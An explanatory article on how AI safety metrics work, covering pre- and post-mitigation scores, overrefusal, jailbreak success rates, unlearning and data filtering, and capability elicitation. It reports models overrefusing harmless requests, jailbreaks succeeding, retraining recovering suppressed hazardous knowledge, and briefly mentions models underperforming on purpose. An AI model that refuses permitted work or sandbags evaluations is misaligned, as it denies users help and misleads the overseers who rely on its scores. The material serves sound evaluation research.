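# Robustness of AI safety metrics and the conclusions that post-mitigation scores allow

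## What pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores measure

The companies that build the most capable large language models test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results at release, usually in a system card, a report on the model's training, tests and known risks. Some of these results are pre-mitigation scores, which measure what the model can do without safeguards, such as how many hacking exercises it solves. Post-mitigation scores measure how the model behaves once the developer has trained it to decline certain requests or has put filters around it.

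### Models, systems and mitigations

Strictly, a model is the trained network itself, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus whatever the developer runs around it, such as standing instructions, tools, and filters that read requests and answers. Usage varies, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "model" for the whole system. A reader of any model card therefore has to check whether the filters were running during the test.

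A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce harm from a model. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) groups its mitigations by where they apply. The company builds some into the model's weights by filtering harmful material out of the training data and then training the model to refuse. Around the model, classifiers (programs that label text as allowed or forbidden) warn users or block unsafe use. The company also monitors customer accounts and suspends those that misuse the product. A test that sends prompts straight to the model and grades the answers can only measure the effect of mitigations in the weights, so account suspensions may work very well without changing the score.

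Testers examine the pre-mitigation model, which has no safety refusals or filters, to estimate what the model can do. The post-mitigation model has the safety training, and sometimes the filters, of the released version or a version close to it. For example, OpenAI (2025) reports in the o3-mini system card that outside testers worked on a near-final checkpoint (a saved state of the model from late in training) and that the company judged their findings to remain valid for the version it launched.

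A model may have no true pre-mitigation version. Suppose a developer trains a raw model on a large body of text, then runs one further stage of training that rewards both good answers to chemistry questions and refusals to help with nerve agents. Before that stage, the model follows instructions badly, so it would do poorly on a chemistry test for reasons unrelated to safety. After that stage, it refuses dangerous requests, so no saved checkpoint is both skilled and willing to answer them. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers who train for usefulness and refusal together must therefore build a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests, specifically for evaluation. OpenAI says it actively trained the pre-mitigation o3-mini to be helpful and not to refuse, even where the answer would be unsafe.

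So the "pre-mitigation" model and the released model are often trained separately from a shared earlier model, rather than one being made from the other. The gap between their scores reflects every difference in that separate training, including but not limited to refusal. It doesn't capture the effect of mitigations applied before the two diverged, because both models have them. OpenAI lists the removal of sensitive chemical and biological content from training data among o1's mitigations, but it distinguishes its pre-mitigation models only by their later training, so the "pre-mitigation" o1 presumably had that mitigation too.

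### The common metrics

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines to answer. Whether a given rate is good depends on what the tester asked. In one exercise for the o3-mini system card, red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) put the same kinds of query to three models. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the queries, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%, but OpenAI added in a footnote that not all of the queries necessarily called for refusal.

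OpenAI's not_unsafe metric is the share of responses that do not violate the company's content policy, whether or not the model refuses. If a model refuses 430 of 500 harmful requests, answers 60 with harmless generalities and answers 10 with forbidden material, its refusal rate is 86%, but its not_unsafe score is 490/500, or 0.98. An automated grader classifies the responses, and it can make mistakes.

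The companion metric, not_overrefuse, is the share of benign requests that the model complies with. The test prompts superficially resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's examples are asking for a Spanish translation of "How do I build a bomb?" and asking how to kill a Python process, which is a routine computing task. A model that helps with 180 of 200 such requests scores 0.90.

The not_unsafe and not_overrefuse scores are meaningful only together. A model that refuses every prompt never produces forbidden content, so it scores a perfect 1.00 on not_unsafe despite being useless. GPT-4o comes fairly close to this extreme in the o1 card's results for prompts that combine text and images, where it scores higher than o1 on not_unsafe but far lower on not_overrefuse.

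| Model | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (invented) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers everything, harmful requests included (invented) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, text and image prompts | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| o1, text and image prompts | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At these scores, GPT-4o would produce 10 unsafe outputs and fail 520 harmless requests per thousand prompts of each kind, while o1 would produce 40 unsafe outputs and fail 40 harmless requests. Much of GPT-4o's apparent safety on this test may have come from declining indiscriminately. Someone who read only the not_unsafe column would miss this and conclude that o1 was four times as dangerous.

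System cards do not always report a not_overrefuse score to match each not_unsafe score. OpenAI reports that not_unsafe on a harder set of text prompts rose from 0.713 for GPT-4o to 0.92 for o1, but it gives no not_overrefuse score for benign prompts of matching difficulty. The easier sets offer some reassurance, since o1 did slightly better than GPT-4o on their harmless requests (0.93 against 0.91 on the standard set). OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini breaks not_unsafe down into categories such as hate and self-harm but gives a single not_overrefuse score for all of them together (0.84 for o3). A reader cannot tell from that score whether o3 refused harmless questions about self-harm, for example, more often than other harmless questions.

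Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a scorer counts as having produced the forbidden output. Most such attempts are jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and 36 succeed, the rate is 3.6%. The denominator needs checking because the same results can give a very different rate when counted per forbidden output. If the attackers sought 20 forbidden outputs and the 36 successes covered 12 of them, that rate is 60%.

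Task accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves. A model that correctly answers 31 of 50 questions about laboratory technique scores 62%. Developers use accuracy mainly to estimate capability, and refusals can make that estimate too low because most scoring rules count them as wrong answers.

### Reliability, validity and robustness

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what its user claims it measures. For example, a model might score 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97 in four runs on the same 300 harmful requests in English, which makes the test reliable. But if the developer claims that the model does not assist with harmful requests, and the score falls to 0.80 when the same requests are in Portuguese, the English test is not valid for that claim. More runs in English would not have revealed the problem.

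A metric is robust if the conclusion drawn from it stays the same when testers change things that should not matter to the claim. Which changes should not matter depends on the claim. Switching the prompts to Portuguese should not affect the claim that "the model refuses to help with weapons", but it may legitimately affect the claim that "the English-language filter catches weapons requests". The score itself can change as long as the conclusion holds. If rephrasing the prompts moves a score from 0.97 to 0.95, the metric is robust for the claim that the score is above 0.9, but not for the claim that the model beats a rival at 0.96.

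GPT-4o's jailbreak results in the o3-mini card show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of test. OpenAI reports a safety score of 1.00 on jailbreaks collected from real ChatGPT traffic, 0.97 on jailbreaks written by human red teamers, and 0.37 on StrongReject, an academic benchmark on which the company counts only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques for each prompt. All three scores could be reliable, but they support different claims, and "GPT-4o resists jailbreaks" is too vague for any of them to settle.

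A score can change because the model changed, even if the metric is reliable. GPT-4o scored 0.713 on OpenAI's harder refusal set in the o1 system card of December 2024 and 0.80 on a set of the same name in the o3-mini system card eight weeks later. OpenAI explains that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models, which may differ from the versions at launch, so the two scores may well come from different versions of GPT-4o.

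### Where the labels came from

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a company policy on catastrophic risk dated 18 December 2023, did much to popularize the terms pre-mitigation and post-mitigation. Its scorecard had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each category received a grade of low, medium, high or critical, once before mitigations and once after. In cybersecurity, for example, medium meant the model made skilled attackers markedly more productive, and high included the ability to develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help.

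Under the policy, OpenAI could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and could develop further only those with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below. OpenAI applied this rule in its 2024 system cards. A "score" here is a grade that a committee assigns after looking at many test results, not a percentage on one test. OpenAI noted that limiting deployment to trusted parties might count as an effective mitigation, so the same weights could in principle get a worse post-mitigation grade for a public release than for a restricted one.

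OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the evidence, rated both o1 and o3-mini medium overall before mitigations and kept the same grades after them. OpenAI says this was to err on the side of caution. Both models would therefore have satisfied the deployment rule without any mitigations, and their post-mitigation grades contain no information about how well the safety training worked.

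The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) abandoned this arrangement. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part, and redefined the remaining levels as capability thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a qualitatively new route. Testers check for these thresholds using a version of the model that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, and they record the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, a separate Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, which safeguards are in place, how effective they are and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and company leadership decides.

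The new scheme is clearer than the old one, in which a single post-mitigation grade combined what the model could do with how well the protections held. It calls for separate evidence on each. But its test for release is vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger and so commits the company to very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands and which it merely allows or encourages. OpenAI does undertake to identify an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the general standard for release has no number attached, and an outsider cannot check a model against it as they could at least check "medium or below".

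OpenAI still used the labels High and Critical in September 2026. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, meaning that with suitable tools and access Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Better safeguards would not lower this rating, because it measures ability. The labels may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

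Other developers have used less precise terms. Bowen and colleagues surveyed published safety reports in early 2025 and found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without saying how low its refusal rate was. Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous-capability results only for the post-mitigation model. The labels are too imprecise to compare companies, so a comparison has to start from what each company actually tested.

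### Four claims that readers draw from a score

Readers usually want a post-mitigation score to support one of four claims: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the safeguard works, that the release is safe, or that one model is safer than another. These claims are easy to confuse, and a score that is good evidence for one can be almost useless as evidence for another.

Saying that a model lacks an ability is a claim about the most it could do. Given 12 attempts at each, the released version of o1 solved 13% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk low, but cautioned that its evaluations give a lower bound on the model's ability, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

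Saying that a safeguard works is a claim about how much difference it makes. If a model has a not_unsafe score of 0.98 with safety training and 0.97 without it, the training accounts for only 0.01, even though the final score is high.

Whether a release is safe depends on the whole system, the people who use it and the harm at stake. If users send 100,000 harmful requests a day and 1% of the answers are unsafe, the system gives 1,000 unsafe answers a day. The score is 0.99 whether those answers are insults, which might be tolerable, or working instructions for a weapon, which might not be.

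Which of two models looks safer can depend on the test, so "this model is safer than that one" may not be the easiest of the four claims to support, even though any constant error in a test should cancel out. In the o1 card, red teamers who compared anonymous answers from o1 and GPT-4o rated o1 safer in about 60% of cases and GPT-4o safer in 28%. But in a public jailbreaking contest described in the same card, attacks seeking harmful text succeeded 6% of the time against o1 and about 3.5% of the time against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes o1's higher rate to its longer and more detailed answers once an attacker had got past the refusal. In a second contest a few weeks later, with different topics and a stricter definition of success, OpenAI found the order reversed, with attacks succeeding 1.9% of the time against o1 and 4.0% against GPT-4o.

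## Telling refusal from lost capability

A low score after mitigation may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but refuses. The difference matters because rephrasing a request can sometimes get past a refusal but cannot draw out knowledge the model lacks. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the developer tested, which mitigations were running, and whether the model refuses the kind of task tested.

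### The checkpoint and the safeguards

OpenAI's o1 system card describes the model behind the dangerous-capability results as "near-final, post-mitigation". On several tests, this model did worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, o1 solved 13% of the university-level ones and o1-preview solved 25%. On MLE-bench, in which a model enters past data-science competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them with ten attempts, 13 percentage points more than o1. OpenAI attributed the hacking gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following.

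An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon gave a further explanation, that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. He said the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange and argued that results from a weaker checkpoint could not show that the released model was safe. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive reply two days later.

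Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI had not found time to mention the discrepancy, which overstates this part of his case, because the card does say "near-final". But nobody could have guessed from that phrase that the remaining training made a noticeable difference. He also presumes that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had the final o1, whereas OpenAI says METR had an earlier checkpoint. At least for the persuasion tests, OpenAI had updated the o1-preview results to those of its final checkpoint, so the card compared the final o1-preview with a near-final o1.

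If Roon is right, the published scores understate what the released o1 could do. They may still be a useful lower bound if the last stretch of training did not remove any ability. Refusal scores from an earlier checkpoint are harder to apply to the released model, because further training can make refusals more or less frequent.

A test score depends on the safeguards in place during the test as well as on the checkpoint. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an early version of o3 adapted to search the web and write long reports. On 55 handwritten requests involving personal data, the post-mitigation system scored 0.96 and a version that OpenAI calls "rails free" scored 0.69. The privacy mitigations include both safety training and a system-level blocklist, so the gap of 0.27 doesn't show how often the model would refuse without the blocklist.

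Models also refuse some tasks that seem harmless. OpenAI found that o1-preview often refused to reimplement the OpenAI API, the interface through which programmers use the company's models, and this lowered its score on a test of autonomous work. When refusals were too common for a meaningful score, OpenAI sometimes left the post-mitigation model out. The o1 card has no post-mitigation o1 result for writing political persuasion, because the model refuses, and no overall post-mitigation result for a comparison with biology experts, because the models consistently refuse at certain stages. Omitting these results was better than reporting zeros, which many readers would have mistaken for inability.

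### Splitting a score into refusals and errors

Where refusals count as wrong answers, an accuracy score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on the questions answered

The score is S = (1 − r) × a, where r is the share of questions refused and a is the accuracy on the rest. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right, its score is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

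To find what the model would score if it never refused, one would need to know how it would do on the 40 refused questions. If b is its accuracy on those, the score without refusals is S + r × b. The tester cannot observe b, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which gives a bound:

S ≤ score without refusals ≤ S + r

In the example, the score without refusals is somewhere between 30% and 70%. If the model refuses everything, then S = 0% and r = 100%, and the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the test contains no information about ability. By contrast, a model that scores 0% without refusing anything has tried every question and failed, which is real evidence of inability on that test. (It is still not conclusive, since weak tools or deliberate underperformance can also produce a low score.)

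The model's 50% accuracy on the 60 questions it answered may not reflect its accuracy on all 100, because it refuses by topic rather than at random, and the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose the 60 answered questions are ordinary textbook biology and the 40 refused ones concern dangerous pathogens. If the pathogen questions require specialist knowledge, the model might get only 4 of them right, bringing its total to 34%. If they ask for well-known but sensitive facts, it might get 36 right, bringing its total to 66%.

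The question format can narrow the range a little. If each question has four options, blind guessing gets a quarter right on average, so a model that answered all 40 refused questions should gain about 10 points even if it knew nothing. This raises the lower end of the range from 30% to about 40%.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may answer a question about a hazardous procedure with accurate generalities and leave out the critical step. A grader will mark this answer as wrong, even though the model may be able to supply the missing step. If testers count only explicit refusals in r, the upper end of the range will be too low.

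The bound holds only if the mitigation changed nothing except refusals. A reader can partly check this when the developer publishes a pre-mitigation score for the same test. If that score falls between S and S + r, refusals alone could explain the gap, though other causes may have contributed. If it falls outside that range, something else must differ between the two models or test runs.

### Biology results for deep research

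The deep research system card has examples that pass this check and examples that fail it. OpenAI tested a pre-mitigation version of the model, which had "a different post-training procedure" and lacked the released model's additional safety training. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

| Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation | Can refusals explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
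| Long-form biological risk questions | above 20% in each category (no browsing) | 0% on the physical steps | Yes, entirely |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice (browsing) | 62% | 55% | Yes, if the model refused at least 7% of questions |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | lower than post-mitigation | 28% with browsing, 27% without | No |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice (browsing) | 90% | 90% | No visible gap |

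The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and a model grades the answers against rubrics written with biosecurity specialists. OpenAI reports that the post-mitigation models "reliably refused" and so scored 0% on every stage that involves physical work. With r at or near 100%, the refusal bound is consistent with almost any level of ability in the released model. The evidence about ability comes from the pre-mitigation score, from which OpenAI concluded that the models seemed able to synthesize information relevant to biological risk. The 0% score does show that the safety training worked on these questions as the testers phrased them.

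The virology test has 350 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. The 7-point gap is about 25 questions, so the released model must have refused at least that many if refusals explain all of it. If the refused questions were about as hard as the others, it must have refused nearer 40, or 11% of the set, because the pre-mitigation model would have got some of them wrong anyway. The two percentages alone are not enough to work out how many it refused, and differences in post-training or chance could account for part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the released model scored above the average human baseline, so its mitigations left most of this skill available to users.

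In ProtocolQA, testers insert serious errors into 108 published laboratory protocols, describe the failed result and ask the model how to fix the procedure. Here the order was reversed and the post-mitigation models scored highest, although still well below the median expert score of 42%. Refusals can only lower a score, so something else must have raised the released model's, most likely its separate post-training. OpenAI trained deep research partly on open-ended tasks, with another model grading the answers against rubrics. A version with more of this training may express the same knowledge in a way that scores higher.

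For example, suppose both versions have the knowledge to fix 36 of the 108 protocols. One states the right fix clearly enough to be marked correct 24 times and scores 22%. The other does so 30 times and scores 28%, with no more knowledge of biology. With only 108 questions, each percentage point is about one answer, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's hacking tests indirectly support this explanation. The company manually adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation model, but not those of the released model, to improve its performance without browsing. The pre-mitigation model was apparently not performing as well as it could by default. The o1 card reports an even larger reversal on a task that asked models to look up a published virus genome in a public archive. Post-mitigation o1-preview had a success rate of 100% over ten attempts, while the pre-mitigation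 version had a rate of 0%.

When a developer has tested a model both before and after mitigation, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability. Even that score is a lower bound, so the released model may be able to do more than the pre-mitigation score shows.

The WMDP result is the easiest to interpret. The biology part of this public benchmark has 1,520 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The released model scored 90%, the same as the pre-mitigation model, so it evidently refused few or none of the questions. A model trained to refuse requests for weapons help may still pick the right option in an exam question about the same subject.

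A model can accept a task and still perform below its ability, and a count of refusals would miss that. OpenAI left the pre-mitigation model out of its persuasion tests because "the model does not refuse on this task", and concluded too quickly that the released version already showed the most the model could do. In one of these tests, MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to extract money from another model. OpenAI itself warns that safety mitigations may reduce the capacity for manipulation in this game, and it had found in the o1 card that mitigations significantly reduced what o1-mini and o1-preview obtained.

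### Suppressed and removed knowledge

Some mitigations aim to remove knowledge from the model instead of teaching it to refuse. Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, or they can apply unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. The refusal bound doesn't help with an unlearned model, because the knowledge may still be in the weights in a form that ordinary questions no longer reach. For example, if the model answers every hazardous question and gets most of them wrong, so that S = 30% and r = 0%, the bound puts its ability at exactly 30% whether or not the knowledge remains.

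*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes that an unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data to be unlearned. If that data contributed to a useful skill, the unlearned model should lose the skill too. A method that deliberately preserves the skill may be very useful, but the paper classifies it as suppression or editing.

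Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive to serve as a test. Deeb and Roger (2024) propose a cheaper test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, retraining on some cannot teach the model the others. If its accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, the information must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

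The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned model rises from 30% to 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. A model that has lost the information would still get about 25% by guessing among four options, which in this example would be a recovery rate of about 31%.

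Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others in each run. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so unlearning had hidden most of the information without removing it. Even when they strengthened one method until accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the forgotten dates.

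Deeb and Roger got a different result for random birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model shortly before the unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is therefore close to that of a model with nothing left to recover. They suspect that recently added facts are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to erase. A developer who demonstrates unlearning only on facts added for the test may thus overstate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

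High recovery is strong evidence that a method suppressed the facts, but low recovery is weaker evidence that it removed them. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some might not expose the others. The test also requires independent facts, which rules out skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next, and it does not cover deduction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often reconstruct it by reasoning from related facts that it kept. For instance, a model might be unable to name the city where someone was born but still know which hospital they were born in and where that hospital is. The paper's remedy is to find these chains of reasoning and unlearn enough of the supporting facts to break them, which deletes more than the original target.

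A good enough data filter avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They compared these models with ones protected by circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text.

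One experiment by O'Brien and colleagues helps distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. They trained both filtered and circuit-broken models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models did not improve, so the articles could not have taught the answers, and the circuit-broken models must have kept them. Even when trained directly on biothreat-related papers, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods.

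The filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge, but they did well on a set of 1,000 biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore score much higher than the same model without search. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

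O'Brien and colleagues also found that models can score well above chance on the usual benchmark without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, against 25% for random guessing, so a filtered model that scores 46% may have no relevant knowledge left. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested a version that scores each answer separately without showing the alternatives, and on that version the filtered models fell to chance.

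Evidence from 2026 makes filtering look less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each protected model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. These are their results for the largest size:

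| Protection | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The token count in the first row is about 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens of retraining that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve once the model picks up the vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most efficient retraining settings for each model, and their models were much smaller. The claim that filtering resists retraining is therefore too general to accept without knowing what the attacker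 had to recover and how hard the testers tried.

In the last row, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted normal training every 50 steps to push the model away from predicting medical documents. The resulting model needed 20 times as much retraining as one that had never been trained on those documents. Some of the difference may come from erasing medical knowledge that the filter had missed. But once that knowledge is gone there is nothing more to remove, and most of the extra retraining probably reflects resistance to learning. Deeb and Roger argued in 2024 that the amount of retraining needed is a poor test of removal for methods that make retraining slower. When they tried their own test on one such method, with a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model.

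All these tests need an unprotected model for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a case that lacked one. Researchers had retrained Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, on the viral genomes that its developers had excluded, and some of its hazardous abilities improved. But no one had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so it was impossible to tell how much ability the filtering had removed. The paper's own experiment uses protein models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of filtering, and measures the computation needed to recover what each one lost.

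The same paper discusses a technique that could supply the comparison with fewer resources. Developers confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training and remove that part before release. One training run then produces two models, one with the ability and one without. Separate post-training, which confounded the comparison for deep research, would not affect the gap between their scores.

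How much removal matters depends on who can change the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. Suppression may be enough for a model that users can query but not retrain, but it is difficult to verify because testers cannot try every prompt. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so a low score on ordinary questions is poor evidence that the knowledge is out of reach.

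## How much effort went into drawing out the model's ability

A model can score below its ability even if it never refuses and has lost no knowledge, because the testers may have prompted it badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Elicitation means trying to draw out that ability through better prompts and tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

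A capability score is normally a lower bound, because success on a sound test shows that the model can do the task, while failure shows only that it did not do so under those conditions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across typical examples of a task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. To show that a model does not possess an ability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and the result would still not cover what fine-tuning or better tools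 could add.

METR's test of an early o1 checkpoint in 2024 is a good example of how much the conditions matter. METR ran the model inside a scaffold, which is software that carries out a model's commands on a computer and returns the results so that it can work through many steps. In a simple scaffold, OpenAI reports, o1 seemed weaker than a model already on public release. METR then adapted the scaffold slightly, partly by having o1 select among six options at each step. With this change, o1 did about as well as humans working under a two-hour limit per attempt, and better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The Claude score came from the simple scaffold, so the result is better evidence about o1's ability than about which model was stronger.)

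METR did not accept even the improved score as a good upper bound. It estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model misused its tools. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, for example, and 70% of its 60 failures (42) are spurious, excluding those 42 raises its score to 40 out of 58, or 69%. If all 42 would have succeeded without the fault, the score would be 82%. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it could not have fixed every mismatch by itself.

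### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The report should give the full prompt, the number of worked examples in it, and the number of other prompts the testers tried. Small changes in wording can change a score, and so can details unrelated to the task. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers who try twenty prompts and report the best one should choose it using a separate set of questions, because the highest of twenty scores is partly luck.

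The report should list which tools the model could use and how often. OpenAI gave o1 a version of Linux with common hacking tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. This description is fairly complete, and it shows that even a very skilled model would fail a challenge that takes 80 rounds. The tools also have to work. When OpenAI tested deep research without web access, it checked that every challenge was still solvable and downloaded the necessary software packages in advance. Otherwise, a failure caused by a missing package could have been mistaken for a lack of skill.

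Whether all models should get the same scaffold depends on what the testers want to claim. To rank models, they need a fixed scaffold. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, runs every model in one open scaffold, OpenCode. Testers who want to estimate the most that a particular model can do need the scaffold that suits it best, and METR's simple scaffold evidently didn't suit o1. A report that uses one scaffold for both purposes may rank the models fairly and still understate what each can do.

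### Attempts and token budgets

A model that fails once may succeed on a later try. OpenAI reports its hacking results as pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts. With web access, deep research solved 29.6% of professional-level challenges on a single attempt and 70% at pass@12. OpenAI describes running 16 attempts and scoring "the best set". If that means the 12 most successful attempts, the 70% is really a score for 16 attempts.

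It is not possible to work out one figure from the other. If every challenge were equally hard, with a success chance p on each independent attempt, the share solved within k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If every challenge had the same 29.6% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, the model would solve 98.5% of them within 12 attempts, far above the actual 70%. The challenges must therefore differ a great deal, with the model solving some on most attempts and others on none, so a reader needs both the single-attempt and 12-attempt figures. The 12-attempt figure is more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked. For a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test, the single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience.

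Token budgets matter more as models take on longer tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. They allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens per attempt as published evaluations usually do. For three of the benchmarks, the usual limits come from published reports:

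| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |

Larger budgets substantially raised scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of command-line tasks and the cybersecurity tests, though other benchmarks gained less. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that tests this year's model with last year's budget may therefore understate the new model's ability by more than it understated the old one's, and the published scores would then make progress look slower than it is.

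McFadyen and colleagues also let models resubmit answers up to 999 times. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, they told the model whether each answer was correct. Resubmission raised scores on all five, and the feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software engineering benchmark. A report should therefore state how many answers the model could submit and what feedback it received after each one. Real hackers get this kind of feedback from the system they attack, so a hacking test that withholds it may understate the danger.

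Scores may keep rising as the token budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system was still improving at the top of the range. The paper measures improvement in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Drawing more independent solutions and keeping the best gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of 110 solutions is ten times as likely to be in a batch of 100 as in a batch of 10. Beyond a certain budget, the agents gained less than this from continuing a single session, so starting several fresh sessions became a better use of the tokens. Testers who try only one very long session may therefore miss some of the model's ability.

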